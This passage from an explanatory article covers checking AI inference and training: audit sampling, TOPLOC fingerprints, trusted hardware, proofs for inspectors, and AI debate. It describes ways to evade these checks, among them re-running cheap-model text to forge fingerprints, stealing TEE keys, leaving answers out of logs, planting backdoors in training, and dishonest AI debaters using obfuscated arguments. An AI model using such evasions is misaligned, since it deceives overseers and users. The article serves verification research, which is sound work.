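With s at 1%, a single false answer goes undetected 99% of the time. The chance that all false answers go undetected falls to 37% when there are 100 of them, and to less than 1% when there are 500. Suppose Alice secretly uses a cheaper model for 100,000 of her 10 million monthly requests. Re-running one answer in 10,000 would miss this in only about one month in 22,000, and would cost about 10 cents a month.

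Sampling alone is therefore a poor defence against a single theft. If an auditor checks 1% of answers, the penalty for cheating has to be more than 99 times the gain from one false answer. Secretly using a cheaper model saves Alice at most 0.01 cents per answer, so a one-cent penalty is enough. For a false $1,000 insurance claim, the penalty would have to be more than $99,000.

The auditor's GPU may round differently from Alice's, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. The last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces 4,096 numbers for each token, and rounding affects the largest ones least. Every 32 tokens, Alice saves the 128 largest and their positions as a 258-byte polynomial. The auditor runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster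 than generating it one token at a time, and compares the resulting numbers with Alice's.

In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 of the 128 values failed to match in size, which was below the cutoff of 38. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches. The method also detected every change of model in the tests, without false alarms.

Ong and colleagues compare these fingerprints with zkLLM, which they estimate would take 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate includes a new commitment to the weights for every token, although a prover needs only one for the whole model. The gap is now much smaller. FlashProve takes about 9 milliseconds of GPU time per token, while TOPLOC took 0.26 milliseconds on a smaller model.

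A more serious weakness of TOPLOC is that Alice can have a cheap model write the answer, then run the text through the expensive model once to get valid fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the expensive model processed the text, but not that it generated it. This trick wouldn't work against a FlashProve proof, which covers the choice of each token. Ong and colleagues also expect TOPLOC to have difficulty detecting small changes to the weights or prompt. The auditor still needs the weights.

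### What trusted hardware adds

TEEs can cover every answer with the least overhead. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends their protection to the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

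A TEE's signature can be trusted only if its signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published *TEE.fail*, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from fully updated machines. They could then run a model outside the protected area and still pass NVIDIA's check. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that stealing keys this way is practical and "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

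Intel (2025) considers physical attacks like this out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. The attacker needs access to the machine, so the danger depends on who owns it. Alice can easily attach the device to servers in a building she owns, but not to servers she rents in someone else's data centre.

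A service can combine TEEs with the other methods. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes accepting a TEE's signature provisionally, while allowing challenges and requiring validity proofs for randomly chosen answers. In simulations, this added 7 cents per query. A full proof of a 1,024-token Maverick answer now costs less than a cent, so the combination probably makes sense mainly for answers too long for today's provers.

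### Training bought from strangers

Suppose Dana pays strangers $1 million to train a model. If a prover were as efficient at training as FlashProve is at inference, a full proof would cost about $100 million. Under Verde, she would hire a second provider and settle any disagreement by bisection. If reproducible arithmetic made training take 67% longer, as it did for Llama-1B on an A100, the two runs would cost about $3.3 million in total.

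The usual drawbacks of challenges matter less here. Dana has already waited weeks for the training, so a few more days make little difference. The first provider already has the weights and data, so showing them to a second gives away little more. But the two providers must not be the same person under different names, because Verde works only if at least one of them is honest.

She could save most of the cost of the second run by having someone re-run a random 1% of the steps, but a provider who planted a backdoor in ten steps would escape detection 90% of the time.

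Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project in which untrusted computers generated these answers. Validators checked the answers' TOPLOC fingerprints up to 100 times as fast as the computers had generated the text. They could also choose to check only a random sample. They rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones.

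For a small fine-tuning job, Dana may not need a second provider. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the slow end, proving 1,000 steps would take 69 GPU-hours, or about $200 at the H100 price. The total is this low because the job itself costs only about 20 cents.

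### Showing an inspector which model ran

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company has been serving the public the same model that passed its safety tests. Few outsiders can re-run the model, and the company wants to keep its weights secret. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

The company can commit to its weights and its log of answers, and the inspector can then ask for proofs of 300 answers chosen at random instead of every answer. If 1% of the logged answers came from another model, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one. For short answers from a model like Maverick, the 300 proofs would cost about $2.30, so cost is not the main obstacle. But the prover has to handle the company's actual model and conversations as long as its real ones.

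The harder problem is that a company can leave answers out of the log. A proof shows that a logged answer came from the declared model, but it does not reveal a second model whose answers the company never logged. The inspector could pose as a customer, keep the answers she receives, and later demand proofs for them.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are another option. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) runs safety tests inside a TEE, so the developer can keep the model private and the auditor can do the same with the questions. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that passed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs of signed certificates that let auditors check afterwards which code ran on a given day.

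*PAL*M* (2026), which uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to certify properties of large models, assumes that the H100 GPU itself is trustworthy. But a developer under inspection may own the machines and have a strong reason to attack them. An inspector would do better to have the tests run on machines that the developer can't access, or to ask for validity proofs.

These methods are still mostly research projects. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders can get reliable evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The workshop covered TEEs, validity proofs, re-runs and physical sensors.

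### Correct execution and correct answers

Both designs show only that the stated program was run, not that its answer is true. If a model outputs that Sydney is the capital of Australia, Alice can produce a valid proof of that output. A challenge would fail, because Carol would get the same wrong answer when she re-ran the model.

In the insurance case, someone could submit an old photo of a flood, and the contract would still pay Dana if the proof was valid. Dana's strangers could carry out every training step correctly on poisoned data. A declared model can pass an inspector's tests and still behave badly on questions the tests didn't include. These problems require evidence about the photo, the data or the model's behaviour. A proof can only tie that evidence to the right program.

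### Disputes without a program to re-run

Many important questions, such as whether a medical plan is sensible, have no agreed program that Carol could run. AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies a similar dispute structure to them. Here Alice and Carol are AI systems, and the judge is a person with limited time. Alice breaks her answer into smaller claims and Carol attacks one of them. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to decide.

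Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed a version called doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes out her whole argument step by step, Carol points to a step she thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains, the judge does much less work than it would take to answer the question alone. The method is called doubly efficient because the honest debater's work also stays manageable. But Alice must be able to write out an argument in which a person could judge every step.

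Without that full argument, a dishonest Alice in a debate can split a false claim into many plausible ones. Carol knows something is wrong but can't tell where because, unlike in a rollup, she has no program to re-run. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has appeared in experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has Carol give each smaller claim a probability instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. An honest Carol can defeat a false argument this way without knowing exactly where the error is.

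An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Without stability, the method is still sound but may not be complete, so the judge may reject a true answer. Buhl and colleagues (2025) used debate in a proposed safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe. They needed further assumptions about how developers train and use the system before they could infer honesty from success in debates.
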